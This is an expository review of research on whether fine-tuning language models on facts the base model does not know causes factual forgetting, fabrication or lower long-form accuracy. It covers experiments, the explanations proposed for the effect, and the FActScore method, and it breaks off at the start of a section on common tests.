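# Whether the effects of fine-tuning on unknown facts extend beyond short-answer question answering

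## What was found in short-answer question answering?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the longest stage of building one, developers run a huge body of text through the network and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it predicts each next token better. The parameters come to encode facts as a by-product, because predicting the word after "the capital of France is" requires some association between France and Paris. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained to follow instructions.

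Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect requests paired with good responses, written by people or by other models, and train the base model to reproduce the responses. When the requests are varied, such as summarising a letter or explaining a tax rule, this is called instruction tuning. The writers cannot see what the base model learned in pretraining, so some responses will contain facts it lacks.

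Several researchers had suspected that fine-tuning a model on unknown facts teaches it to make things up, because the training rewards it for statements that nothing in its parameters supports. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a controlled experiment, and much of the later work builds on its design. The experiment used closed-book question answering, in which a model answers factual questions from its parameters alone, without documents or a search engine. The answers are a few words long, so a program can mark them against a reference. The experiment found that the fine-tuning did harm, though the conditions mattered a good deal. It leaves open whether the same harm occurs in long answers, ordinary instruction tuning, step-by-step reasoning or other languages, and its details determine what evidence would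 answer that question.

### Sorting facts by what the model can produce

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a public dataset built on Wikidata, which stores facts as triplets of subject, relation and object. The triplet (Paris, located in, France) becomes "Where is Paris located?" with the answer "France". Gekhman and colleagues trained on 12 relations, among them birthplace, spouse, record label and capital city, and kept 7 others, such as author and founder, only for testing. They also removed any training question whose subject or object appeared in the test set, so a model has to answer test questions from pretraining rather than by remembering training answers. The base model was PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized model from Google.

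Before training anything, they had to decide which facts the base model already knew. Their procedure, SLiCK (short for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), asks the model each question many times over. A base model does not reliably answer a bare question, so each prompt opens with four solved questions of the same relation to show it the format. SLiCK uses ten such prompts per question, each with a different random choice of solved examples. For every prompt it collects one greedy answer, built from the most probable token at each step, and 16 sampled answers, which let in some randomness. That makes 170 answers per question and more than 15 million for the whole dataset. The results sort each question into one of four categories:

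- **HighlyKnown**: the greedy answer is right under all ten prompts. "Who founded Science of Mind?" always drew "Ernest Holmes".
- **MaybeKnown**: the greedy answer is right under some prompts and wrong under others. For the capital of Toledo District the model sometimes gave Punta Gorda, which is correct, and sometimes Belmopan.
- **WeaklyKnown**: the greedy answer is never right, but at least one sampled answer is.
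- **Unknown**: none of the 170 answers is right. Asked where Benedict is located (Hubbard County), the model offered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas.

Roughly a third of the questions fell into the Unknown category. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. When the team read 100 answers that did not match, 90 were plainly wrong and the other ten were paraphrases or answers at a different level of detail, so there is some noise in the Unknown label. Still, no fine-tuned model in their comparison of the categories got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right, as one would expect if the base model could not produce those answers.

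They then built training sets of 6,142 questions each, with the same mix of relations, and varied the share of Unknown questions. Each run lasted 50 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set), by which point the model reproduced every training answer. They also recorded accuracy after each epoch and noted when the model did best on a separate development set, which was usually between the fifth and tenth epochs. Stopping at that point is called early stopping.

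### Harm that arrives late

Test accuracy fell as the share of Unknown questions in the training set rose, regardless of how long training lasted. The largest drop was about 14 percentage points. But the training sets were all the same size, so those with more Unknown questions had fewer known ones, and that shortage alone might explain the drop. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues removed the Unknown questions from each set and trained again on the rest.

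With early stopping, removing the Unknown questions from the training sets made almost no difference, so those questions had neither helped nor hurt much. After 50 epochs, models trained on the full sets did worse than models trained on the known questions alone, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown questions. Long training on the known questions alone reduced performance very little.

The speed of learning accounts for the difference. The model fitted known examples quickly and Unknown ones much more slowly. At the early-stopping point it could reproduce most of the known training answers and only a small fraction of the Unknown ones, so the material that does the damage had barely gone in. The team summarised the relation with a linear regression over the checkpoints of all their runs:

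$$\text{Accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_{kn}\,\frac{N_{kn}}{|D|} + \beta_{unk}\,\frac{N_{unk}}{|D|}$$

Here $N_{kn}$ and $N_{unk}$ are the numbers of known and Unknown training examples that the model has learned to reproduce so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. The fitted values were 36.9 for the constant, +7.3 for known examples and −8.3 for Unknown ones, with an $R^2$ of 0.86. If half the training set is Unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about four points (half of 8.3). The measured accuracy for such a set fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs, a loss of 4.2 points.

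The regression alone would be weak evidence of causation, since the number of Unknown examples learned rises with training time and overfitting of every kind. The deletion experiment is stronger evidence because it shows that long training does little harm when the Unknown examples are removed.

A further set of runs used a single category at a time. The figures are percentages of test questions answered correctly.

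| Training set | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown test questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown test questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mix of all four | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

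The most striking result in the paper is in the Unknown-only row. After 50 epochs on unfamiliar facts, the model missed 44% of the HighlyKnown questions, which the base model had answered correctly under every prompt. With early stopping, it still answered 95.6% of them correctly. The bottom row is equally important because it is more like real training data, with the categories in their natural proportions. There, even the full 50 epochs lowered accuracy on HighlyKnown questions by only 2.5 points, though accuracy on MaybeKnown questions fell further, from 67.6% to 61.7%.

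Training on MaybeKnown facts gave the highest accuracy overall, ahead of training only on HighlyKnown facts, which the model knows perfectly. The MaybeKnown set did better on MaybeKnown test questions (69.9% against 60.1%) and lost almost no accuracy on HighlyKnown ones. Training on facts the model recalls unreliably seems to help it recall others like them. Under long training, WeaklyKnown facts did harm similar to that of Unknown facts, but milder. The harm seems to come in degrees, and dividing training facts only into known and unknown hides some of it.

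The seven relations held back from training give a first, modest indication that the effect spreads. Accuracy on them also fell as the Unknown share rose, by up to 6 points. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are located made the model somewhat worse at naming the founders of organisations. The coefficient for learned Unknown examples was −3.0, less than half the size of the −8.3 found for the relations used in training. All of these tests used short factual questions in a single format.

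Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were Unknown, this removed the late decline in accuracy. On the questions the model chose to answer, accuracy was 61.8% both at early stopping and after 50 epochs. The model answered only 58.7% of the test questions at early stopping and 55.6% after 50 epochs, so the higher accuracy partly reflects the questions it skipped. Still, the result suggests that the harm comes from training the model to assert unfamiliar answers rather than from showing it unfamiliar questions.

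The study used only one model. According to the paper, practical advice such as filtering out Unknown examples still needs validation in long-form generation, where it is harder to label examples as unknown and to grade answers. The training data did not include examples from other kinds of task. Adding them would have come closer to ordinary instruction tuning, but could have introduced new facts that the experiment did not control. The paper's other caution is that early stopping may protect less well when a training mixture contains many tasks, each with its own best stopping point.

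### The replication on other models

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) recreated the experiment on open models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, which made the earlier reliance on one proprietary model less of a concern. They used Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Gekhman is an author of both papers, so the replication is not fully independent.

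Kaplan and colleagues dropped the original study's two middle categories and trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts from EntityQuestions. They tested on a separate group of HighlyKnown facts that never appeared in training, so a wrong answer there is a loss of something the model could do before. The original study's evidence of such a loss was less direct, since most of it was a fall in overall test accuracy.

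The smallest model learned the question format in the first one or two epochs, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Then it began to learn the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points to 78%, levelling off once there were none left to learn. By the end, the model reproduced 95% of the unknown facts. When it was trained on the known facts alone, held-out accuracy stayed stable and finished at 96%. The two larger models lost 11 to 12 points compared with training on the known facts alone.

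Accuracy fell more on facts the models knew less well. On held-out MaybeKnown facts, it dropped by about 21 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 18 to 19 in the larger two. The one result in the opposite direction was on WeaklyKnown facts, where the small model got 4–5% correct after training on known facts alone and about 14% after training on the mixture that included unknown ones. Training only on perfectly known facts can therefore also reduce accuracy, as the MaybeKnown results of 2024 had already suggested.

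The two studies isolate the unknown facts in different ways. Gekhman and colleagues replaced known examples with unknown ones while keeping the dataset the same size, then checked the result by deleting the unknown ones. Kaplan and colleagues kept the known examples constant and added or left out the unknown ones, which also changes how much training the model gets. Neither design is perfect alone, but their results agree. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds a third variant that uses invented biographies. Training on unknown facts of one type, such as university attended, more than halved accuracy on known facts of that type and also lowered it on other types and on EntityQuestions. The effect on short-answer questions therefore looks solid across several models. Its cause is disputed, and one leading candidate is interference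 between similar names.

### What "unknown" means

SLiCK records what a model outputs when prompted in a particular way. It does not measure what the parameters store, and they can store a fact that the model does not output.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured whether a model has stored a fact separately from whether it can recall it. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, and had it continue the text or answer a question about it. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"), and required the model to answer all four correctly.

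Frontier models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them directly. Working through intermediate steps before answering let models built to do so recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Small models had stored fewer of the facts. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of them, and the 27-billion version had failed to store 23%.

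These percentages do not translate directly into SLiCK categories. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as not known if the model fails any one of the four questions, whereas SLiCK labels a fact Unknown only if the model fails 170 times in a row, which is a much stricter test. But SLiCK tests each fact in only one direction, with one question template and no intermediate steps, so some Unknown facts may well be in the model's parameters. "Unknown" is therefore best read as "not recalled by this base model under this probe". The same training set can be mostly unknown to a small model and mostly known to a large one, and two studies that both report "50% unknown" may have trained on quite different material.

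The same caution applies to the damage. Gekhman and colleagues note that a wrong answer after fine-tuning could mean either that the model has lost the fact or that it still holds the fact but no longer produces it, and they count both cases together.

### Three outcomes under one word

Both teams use "hallucination" to mean a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer correctly before fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues introduce a clearer term for this, "factual forgetting". Other researchers use "hallucination" for different failures, two of which are relevant here.

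One effect is fabrication, in which a model confidently invents an answer about something it never learned. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measures this directly by training small models on biographies of made-up individuals, then querying them about individuals absent from the training data. A model with no information should spread its probability over the plausible answers. If its error on the true answer is larger than that spread would produce, it has concentrated probability on false answers.

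The other is a lower supported-claim rate, which is measured on long answers. A checker splits each response into atomic claims, short statements that it can verify one by one. The rate is the percentage of these claims that the evidence supports, excluding responses in which the model declines to answer. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) reports this rate among other figures.

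An invented example shows how the three can differ. Before fine-tuning, a model correctly gives 1931 as the birth year of the architect Ada Lindqvist. It declines to answer questions about Tomas Wren, about whom it has no information. It names the wrong prizes when asked directly which ones Lindqvist won, but when asked for her biography, it writes ten true claims that don't mention the prizes.

Suppose that fine-tuning changes only the birth year, to 1934, and that the biography does not mention the year. This is factual forgetting without new fabrication, and the supported-claim rate stays at 100%. Or suppose that the model retains every fact about Lindqvist but now produces the claim that Wren was a Scottish botanist. This is fabrication without forgetting, and a benchmark of Lindqvist biographies would not detect it. Or suppose that the replies to all direct questions stay the same, but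 the biography grows to twenty claims, six of them about those prizes and wrong. The supported-claim rate drops to 70%, although the number of true claims rises from ten to fourteen. The model has forgotten nothing and is no more likely to invent an answer to any given question. It has been trained to write more, so its biography now includes topics on which it was always unreliable.

The short-answer experiments provide evidence about the first of these outcomes, but little about the second and none about the third. They provide little about the second because exact-match marking gives zero to both an invented answer and an honest "I don't know" on a question the model could never answer.

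### What would show that the effect extends

The strongest evidence would come from a similar experiment in the new setting that varies how much of the training material is unknown to the base model and holds everything else fixed. Holding everything else fixed is difficult because responses full of obscure facts also tend to be longer, more detailed and more assured in tone, and any of those features could change how a model answers. Comparing two existing datasets, or two finished models, would not separate the effects of these features from the effect of unknown facts.

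One experiment by Becker and colleagues comes close to the standard. Starting from real instruction data, they label each factual claim in the training responses as known or unknown to the base model, then train on versions in which 100%, 50% or none of the retained factual claims are known. The versions have the same prompts and the same number of answers (1,777) and refusals (302), but the number of claims per response varies somewhat. They describe their other comparisons, between whole methods of preparing data, as correlational.

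Negative results need the same scrutiny. In the 2024 experiment, Unknown examples did no measurable harm until the model had learned them. If a study adds unfamiliar facts to a training mixture, trains briefly and finds no damage, the effect may not extend to that task, or training may have stopped before the effect could begin. The number of epochs is not enough to tell which. Accuracy peaked after five to ten epochs for Gekhman and colleagues and after one or two for Kaplan and colleagues, who used a higher learning rate, a smaller batch size and other models. Dang and colleagues trained for three epochs by default and saw large losses. A reader needs to know how many of the unfamiliar facts the model could reproduce when it was tested.

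## Why might unknown facts in training affect other tasks?

How far the harm is likely to spread depends on its cause. If fine-tuning on unknown facts teaches a model to guess, it could guess in any task that requires a fact it lacks. If new facts instead disturb stored facts about things with similar names, errors about those things should increase, whatever the format of the answer.

Researchers have proposed four explanations: learned guessing, interference, limited capacity, and the surfacing of new facts in unrelated contexts. More than one may be true. Learned guessing mainly explains fabrication, while interference explains factual forgetting. The predictions below about long answers, mixed data, reasoning and other languages are this report's inferences from these explanations, except where they are attributed to a named researcher.

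### Learned guessing

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that fine-tuning can teach a model to guess, according to a summary by the technology site The Decoder. He described a pretrained model as holding something like a graph of linked facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it to read answers from that graph. If a training example asks for the genre of Star Wars and gives "Sci-Fi", the model already has the fact and learns only to report it. If another asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the answer "Solo" never appeared in pretraining, the model has no fact to report. Training still rewards it for giving the correct title, so it learns to give an answer even when the graph doesn't contain one.

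Schulman expected the effect to extend to ordinary instruction tuning. When developers fine-tune a small model on ChatGPT's responses, as in the Alpaca recipe, they train it on facts that it lacks. He predicted that the model would learn both to follow instructions and to hallucinate more.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument but limited it to requests for knowledge, such as "What are common causes of flu". He excluded requests that supply a text to work from and requests for creative writing. A model that has learned to guess should therefore still summarise a document as well as before.

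He also said a model could either memorise an unfamiliar question and answer, which he considered harmless, or generalise from it and learn to make things up. This is hard to reconcile with the short-answer experiments, where the model lost more known facts as it memorised the Unknown examples. Guessing alone does not explain why memorising would make the model lose facts it already had.

One reader of Goldberg's post objected that the argument treats stored knowledge as fixed during fine-tuning. Developers usually update the whole network, so the model may store "Solo" as it would have in pretraining. Another reader cited a figure in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper that shows fewer hallucinations after supervised fine-tuning than in the base model. The comparison shows that hallucinations can decrease overall even if fine-tuning also teaches the model to guess, but it doesn't isolate the effect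 of unknown facts, because fine-tuning changes many other things about how a model responds.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned the argument into a hypothesis they could test. When a model trains on an unfamiliar question, its parameters contain little that links the question to the answer. It can still reduce its loss, the penalty that training minimises, by learning what the answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. The best guess of this kind ignores the question altogether:

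$$P_{\text{blind}} = \underset{P}{\arg\min} \sum_{i \in U} \ell(P, s_i)$$

Here $U$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the training signal for example $i$ (in supervised fine-tuning, the target response) and $\ell$ is the loss. Kang and colleagues call $P$, the distribution over answers, a "blind guess" because it is the same for every question. In supervised fine-tuning the loss on each example is $-\log P(s_i)$, and the total loss is lowest when $P$ matches how often each target response occurs in $U$. They hypothesize that the model learns this distribution during fine-tuning and uses it when a later question is unfamiliar.

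Researchers tested this on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D. They measured how unfamiliar a question was by how little probability the base model gave the correct letter after seeing a few solved examples. They then fine-tuned one model on target letters spread evenly over A to D, and another on targets that were spread evenly for familiar questions but were half B and half C for unfamiliar ones.

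Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, one model moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters and the other towards 50% for B and 50% for C, whichever letter was correct. The two training sets differed only in their unfamiliar examples, so those examples must have determined how the models answered unfamiliar questions.

The second experiment used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short written answers, and measured how unfamiliar a question was by how often the base model got it wrong in 12 attempts. One model was trained on the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. Another was trained on true answers to familiar questions and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones. As the test questions became less familiar, it instead replied "I don't know"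 more often.

A control model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" responses, but these were assigned to questions regardless of familiarity. Its tendency to abstain did not vary with how unfamiliar the question was. The result therefore depends on pairing the responses with questions the model could not answer, and the number of responses alone does not explain it.

Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own answers and receives a score for each. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. Abstaining also lost 3 points in one version and scored 0 in the other. A random guess among four options scores −1.75 on average (a quarter of 2, minus three quarters of 3), so guessing was better than abstaining in the first version and worse in the second. On unfamiliar questions, the models guessed in the first version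 and abstained in the second. Models trained to judge whether an answer is correct behaved similarly. They tended to rate unfamiliar answers as correct if every unfamiliar answer in training had been correct, and as false if every one had been false.

This is strong evidence about what determines a model's answers when it does not know the correct one, but weaker evidence that unfamiliar examples increase fabrication overall, because the short-answer comparisons changed the training signal for those examples and never removed them. The experiments also do not address forgetting. Kang and colleagues limit their account to entirely unfamiliar questions and note that many real questions are partly familiar. They also extended the idea to long biographies and plot summaries.

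The formula sums only over unfamiliar examples, so adding thousands of examples that the model already knows should leave the blind guess unchanged. Adding unfamiliar questions with cautious answers should change it. But a guess that literally ignores the question would not transfer to very different tasks. A model trained on birthplaces and birth years, for example, would sometimes answer "Which year?" with the name of a city. For the effect to reach biographies or another language, the model must have learned something more general, such as stating a specific answer of the right kind without evidence for it.

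### Interference between similar names

Kaplan and colleagues considered two possible explanations for forgetting. They reasoned that if a model forgets because it has learned to guess, any unknown facts should do similar damage, whatever the names in them look like. If it forgets because its internal representations overlap, the damage should fall mainly on facts about similar entities.

To separate these possibilities, they trained a model on invented facts, all about which country a place is in. One set of places had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. The other had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions and training procedure were the same for both sets, and the answers were real countries. The number of new facts ranged from a thousand to a million.

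The model learned all the new facts in every run and still answered at least 90% of the known training questions. Its accuracy on held-out real places fell by 39 percentage points with a million name-like places, but by only 0 to 4 points with the identifiers at every scale. Replacing the real countries with invented ones or random labels hardly changed these losses, so the form of the place name mattered far more than the form of the answer.

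They then built intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place with pieces of an identifier. Before any fine-tuning, they used cosine similarity to measure how close the base model's representation of each kind of name was to its representations of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The more similar a kind of name was to real cities by this measure, the more the model forgot after training on 10,000 facts.

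| New place names | Similarity to real cities before training | Held-out accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The internal representations of the held-out places also shifted during training, by about 5% in the first epoch in both conditions, as the model learned the question format. The shift stopped there with identifiers but continued to about 11% with name-like places.

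Learned guessing could still explain these results. Identifiers look nothing like real places, so a model could learn to guess a country after "Loc_" and treat Milan as before. Names that are partly identifiers would then produce a partial effect, as observed. The movement of the representations favours interference but does not rule out learned guessing. The earlier finding that replacing unknown answers with "I don't know" prevents the late decline is consistent with both explanations, because the replacement removes both the training to guess and the new facts.

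### A simple model of the interference

To explain why overlap should cause forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues treat the network's factual memory as one matrix. Each subject $x$ has a key, the vector $k_x$ that represents it inside the network, and each answer $y$ has an output vector $v_y$. The matrix adds up one product for every stored fact, where $a(x)$ is the answer stored for $x$:

$$W = \sum_{x} v_{a(x)}\, k_x^{\top}, \qquad \text{score}(y, x) = v_y^{\top} W k_x$$

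The score measures how strongly the memory supports answer $y$ for subject $x$, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. Training on a new fact, with subject $n$ and answer $b$, adds another product to the same matrix. That changes the scores for an old subject $o$ as well:

$$\text{change in score}(y, o) = \eta\,\big(v_y \cdot (v_b - \bar{v})\big)\,(k_n \cdot k_o)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and $\bar{v}$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction for the new subject. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, Milan's score for "Greece" also rises, because the keys for Bergadena and Milan point in similar directions. Learning that Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece produces an equally strong update, but it should have little effect on Milan's score.

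The model loses the old fact when the accumulated pushes lift a wrong answer above the right one. Kaplan and colleagues approximate the chance of this as

$$\text{chance of forgetting} \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{d}{S}}\right), \qquad S = \sum_{n} (k_n \cdot k_o)^2$$

where $m$ is the original lead of the right answer over its closest rival, the sum runs over all the new subjects, $d$ is the number of dimensions in a key, and $g$ is a decreasing function. Forgetting should rise with the number of new facts, their overlap with the old one and the learning rate. It should fall when the model was more confident to begin with. The larger losses on MaybeKnown facts than on HighlyKnown ones fit this pattern.

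The derivation simplifies by treating the keys as fixed during training, although the measurements show them moving, and by assuming that every new answer is different, although the experiments reuse the same countries. Kaplan and colleagues use it only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting.

The explanation fails when $S$ is calculated from the similarities in the table. A million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 would give an $S$ of roughly 200,000 or more (a million times 0.45 squared), while ten thousand name-like places could give at most 10,000, even if every key matched perfectly. Yet the identifiers caused a drop of at most 4 points, and the name-like places caused a drop of 10.3. The overlap that matters must be narrower than what this similarity measures.

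Interference should affect any task that uses the disturbed facts. A long biography of a known person should contain more errors if training included many people with similar names, and a chain of reasoning should fail at the step that recalls a damaged fact. The damage may cross languages when the names share spelling or the model represents them similarly. In mixed data, examples without new facts add nothing to $S$, though practising known facts might protect them by increasing $m$. The account gives no reason to expect more fabrication about people the model never knew.

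### Two ways to prevent the forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues also tried to stop the damage, and their attempts provide further evidence about its cause. In self-distillation, they first train the model on known facts alone for one epoch, so that it learns the question format. They keep a frozen copy of this model as a "teacher" and continue training the original, the "student", on known and unknown facts together. The loss has two parts:

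$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda D$$

$$D = \tau^2 \; \underset{j}{\mathrm{mean}}\; \mathrm{KL}(p_j \,\|\, q_j)$$

The task loss $L_{\text{task}}$ rewards the student for predicting the next token of the training answer. The distillation loss $D$, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises it for moving away from the teacher. At each token position $j$, each model scores the possible next tokens. Dividing these scores by a temperature $\tau$ and applying softmax turns them into probabilities, $p_j$ for the teacher and $q_j$ for the student. The temperature controls how sharply the probabilities concentrate on the top tokens. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's probabilities depart from the teacher's, and $D$ averages it over the positions in each example and then over the examples.

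With this penalty, held-out accuracy fell by about 2 points from its peak, compared with about 15 in ordinary fine-tuning. The student still learned almost as many unknown facts.

The other method updates only some of the parameters. A language model of this kind alternates between attention layers, which move information between token positions, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Earlier research had linked the feed-forward layers to storing facts. The figures below are the percentages of questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 answered correctly.

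| Training method | Unknown facts learned | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| All parameters, known facts only | none in training | 95.8 |

Training only the attention layers protected the held-out facts by keeping the model from learning the new ones. This method suits developers who want a model to learn a format and do not care whether it learns the facts in the examples. Kaplan and colleagues are inconsistent about the method's limits. They write in one appendix that preventing forgetting requires training only a single component of the attention layers, but in their results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training the full attention layers worked slightly better than training any single component.

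Self-distillation is more informative about the cause, because the model learns the new facts and keeps most of the old ones. Limiting changes to the model in general does not achieve this. When the team penalised changes to the parameters themselves, the best results on held-out facts stayed near 80%. In the experiment with 10,000 name-like places, they applied the self-distillation penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, and forgetting fell to about 3 points. When they applied it to 76 random tokens instead, forgetting stayed at about 10 points, as in ordinary fine-tuning. Self-distillation seems to protect old facts by preserving the relative probabilities of plausible answers, which are what fine-tuning damages according to the interference account. Both methods also limited factual losses when Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Alpaca data.

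### Limited capacity

A network has a fixed number of parameters, so it can store only so many facts. Near that limit, new facts would have to displace old ones. Kaplan and colleagues predict that if this happens, the losses should spread broadly over what the model knows and grow with the number of new facts.

The results with random identifiers are evidence against the idea that lack of room in the model's memory caused the 39-point loss seen with name-like places. A million new facts take up the same room with either kind of label, and the model learned both sets completely. If lack of room had caused the loss, the identifiers should have caused a similar one. The self-distillation results are also evidence against this explanation, since the model had room for both the old facts and the new.

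The result does not rule out capacity as a factor. Choosing one of roughly 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so a million answers take fewer than 8 million bits, and the network has 1.5 billion parameters. Even counting the information needed to tell the identifiers apart, the experiment may have stayed well below any capacity limit. Capacity is an unlikely explanation for damage from 8,000 unfamiliar facts. It could still matter when developers train a small model on a very large body of new text, and the losses should then appear across topics and languages.

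### New facts in unrelated contexts

*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) reports another kind of spread. After a model learned a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, it began to describe sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion. Sun and colleagues call this "priming", a term from psychology.

They used a language model to write 1,320 short texts, ranging from plain true statements through falsehoods and fantasy to scrambled words. Each text contained one of 12 keywords, drawn from colours, places, jobs and foods. In separate runs, each text took one of the eight places in a training batch for 20 to 40 batches in a row. The rest of the training was ordinary, either instruction tuning on Alpaca or continued pretraining on Wikipedia. The priming score compares the probability of the keyword before and after learning,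 averaged over prompts $T$ on the same theme but unrelated to the text:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword}\mid T)}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword}\mid T)}\right]$$

The best predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword was in its text before training. Priming usually followed when the model gave the keyword a probability below about one in a thousand, and there was very little above that threshold. The pattern held in models from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families. It also appeared after only three presentations of a text, even with 20 batches between them (one text in every 160 training examples), so a varied training mixture did not prevent priming. Priming was much weaker across themes, so a new fact about a colour had little effect on answers about countries or jobs.

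Sun and colleagues tested the role of surprise by rewriting the 48 texts that caused the most priming, adding intermediate ideas before the keyword to make it less surprising. This cut the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original statement. Discarding the largest 8% of the parameter updates gave a median reduction of 96% in PaLM 2. It is unclear why this works, and the team acknowledge that they have not found the mechanism behind priming. In PaLM 2, priming rose as the model memorised the text, which suggested that memorisation might explain priming, but the two did not rise together in Gemma and Llama.

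The experiments show that one new statement can change a model's output in free text, outside a question-and-answer format. They provide less evidence about accuracy. The score is a ratio, so a keyword whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores 100 but still almost never appears. Many of the texts were also false or absurd, and a surprising word is not the same as an unknown fact. Priming, like interference, weakens with distance, but Kaplan and colleagues measure interference by counting old answers that the model loses, while Sun and colleagues measure priming by tracking a new word that it starts to overuse.

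The table shows where each explanation would predict an effect. Every entry is an inference except the one for new facts in unrelated contexts under mixed data, which Sun and colleagues measured.

| Explanation | Long text | Mixed data | Reasoning | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned guessing | More invented claims about unfamiliar subjects | Persists unless other examples teach caution on unfamiliar questions | At steps that need a fact the model lacks | Yes, if the model learns a general habit |
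| Interference | More errors about known subjects that resemble the new ones | Depends on how many overlapping new facts the model learns | At steps that recall a disturbed fact | Mainly where names or their representations overlap |
| Limited capacity | Broad losses, but only after a very large amount of new material | Grows with the total number of new facts | At any step that recalls a displaced fact | Yes, in every language |
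| New facts in unrelated contexts | New words intrude on related themes | Persists at one text in 160 examples | Where a step calls for a word on the same theme | Uncertain, since the intruding word belongs to one language |

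## How is the accuracy of a long answer measured?

The short-answer experiments marked each answer by comparing it with a reference a few words long. A biography has no single correct wording, and most biographies written by models are partly right and partly wrong. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) found that sentences in ChatGPT's biographies contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Marking the whole text as either right or wrong would give a biography with one wrong date the same zero as one that the model made up entirely.

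Their solution, also called FActScore, marks each piece of information separately. Most later work on long answers follows the same steps:

1. A language model splits the response into atomic claims. One sentence about Ylona Garcia's television appearances yields eight, including "She has appeared in ASAP" and "ASAP is a TV show".
2. A search system retrieves passages that bear on each claim. For biographies, Min and colleagues took five passages from the person's Wikipedia page.
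3. A second language model, the checker, reads the claim alongside the passages and decides whether they support it.
4. A program calculates the share of supported claims in each response and averages these shares over all responses.

In symbols, for a response $y$ with a list of claims $A_y$ and a source of evidence $C$:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,], \qquad \text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[f(M_x) \mid M_x \text{ responds}\big]$$

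$M_x$ is the response of model $M$ to prompt $x$, and the condition after the bar excludes prompts that the model declines to answer. Every claim has equal weight, so a wrong profession lowers the score only as much as a wrong month of birth. The score also depends on the source used to check the claims. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, and found support for three of them.

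FActScore differs slightly from the supported-claim rate, which pools the claims from all responses before taking the percentage. Suppose a model writes one biography with 9 of 10 claims supported and another with 10 of 40. The average of the two shares (90% and 25%) is 57.5%, but the pooled rate is 38% (19 of 50) because the longer biography contributes more claims.

### The two common tests

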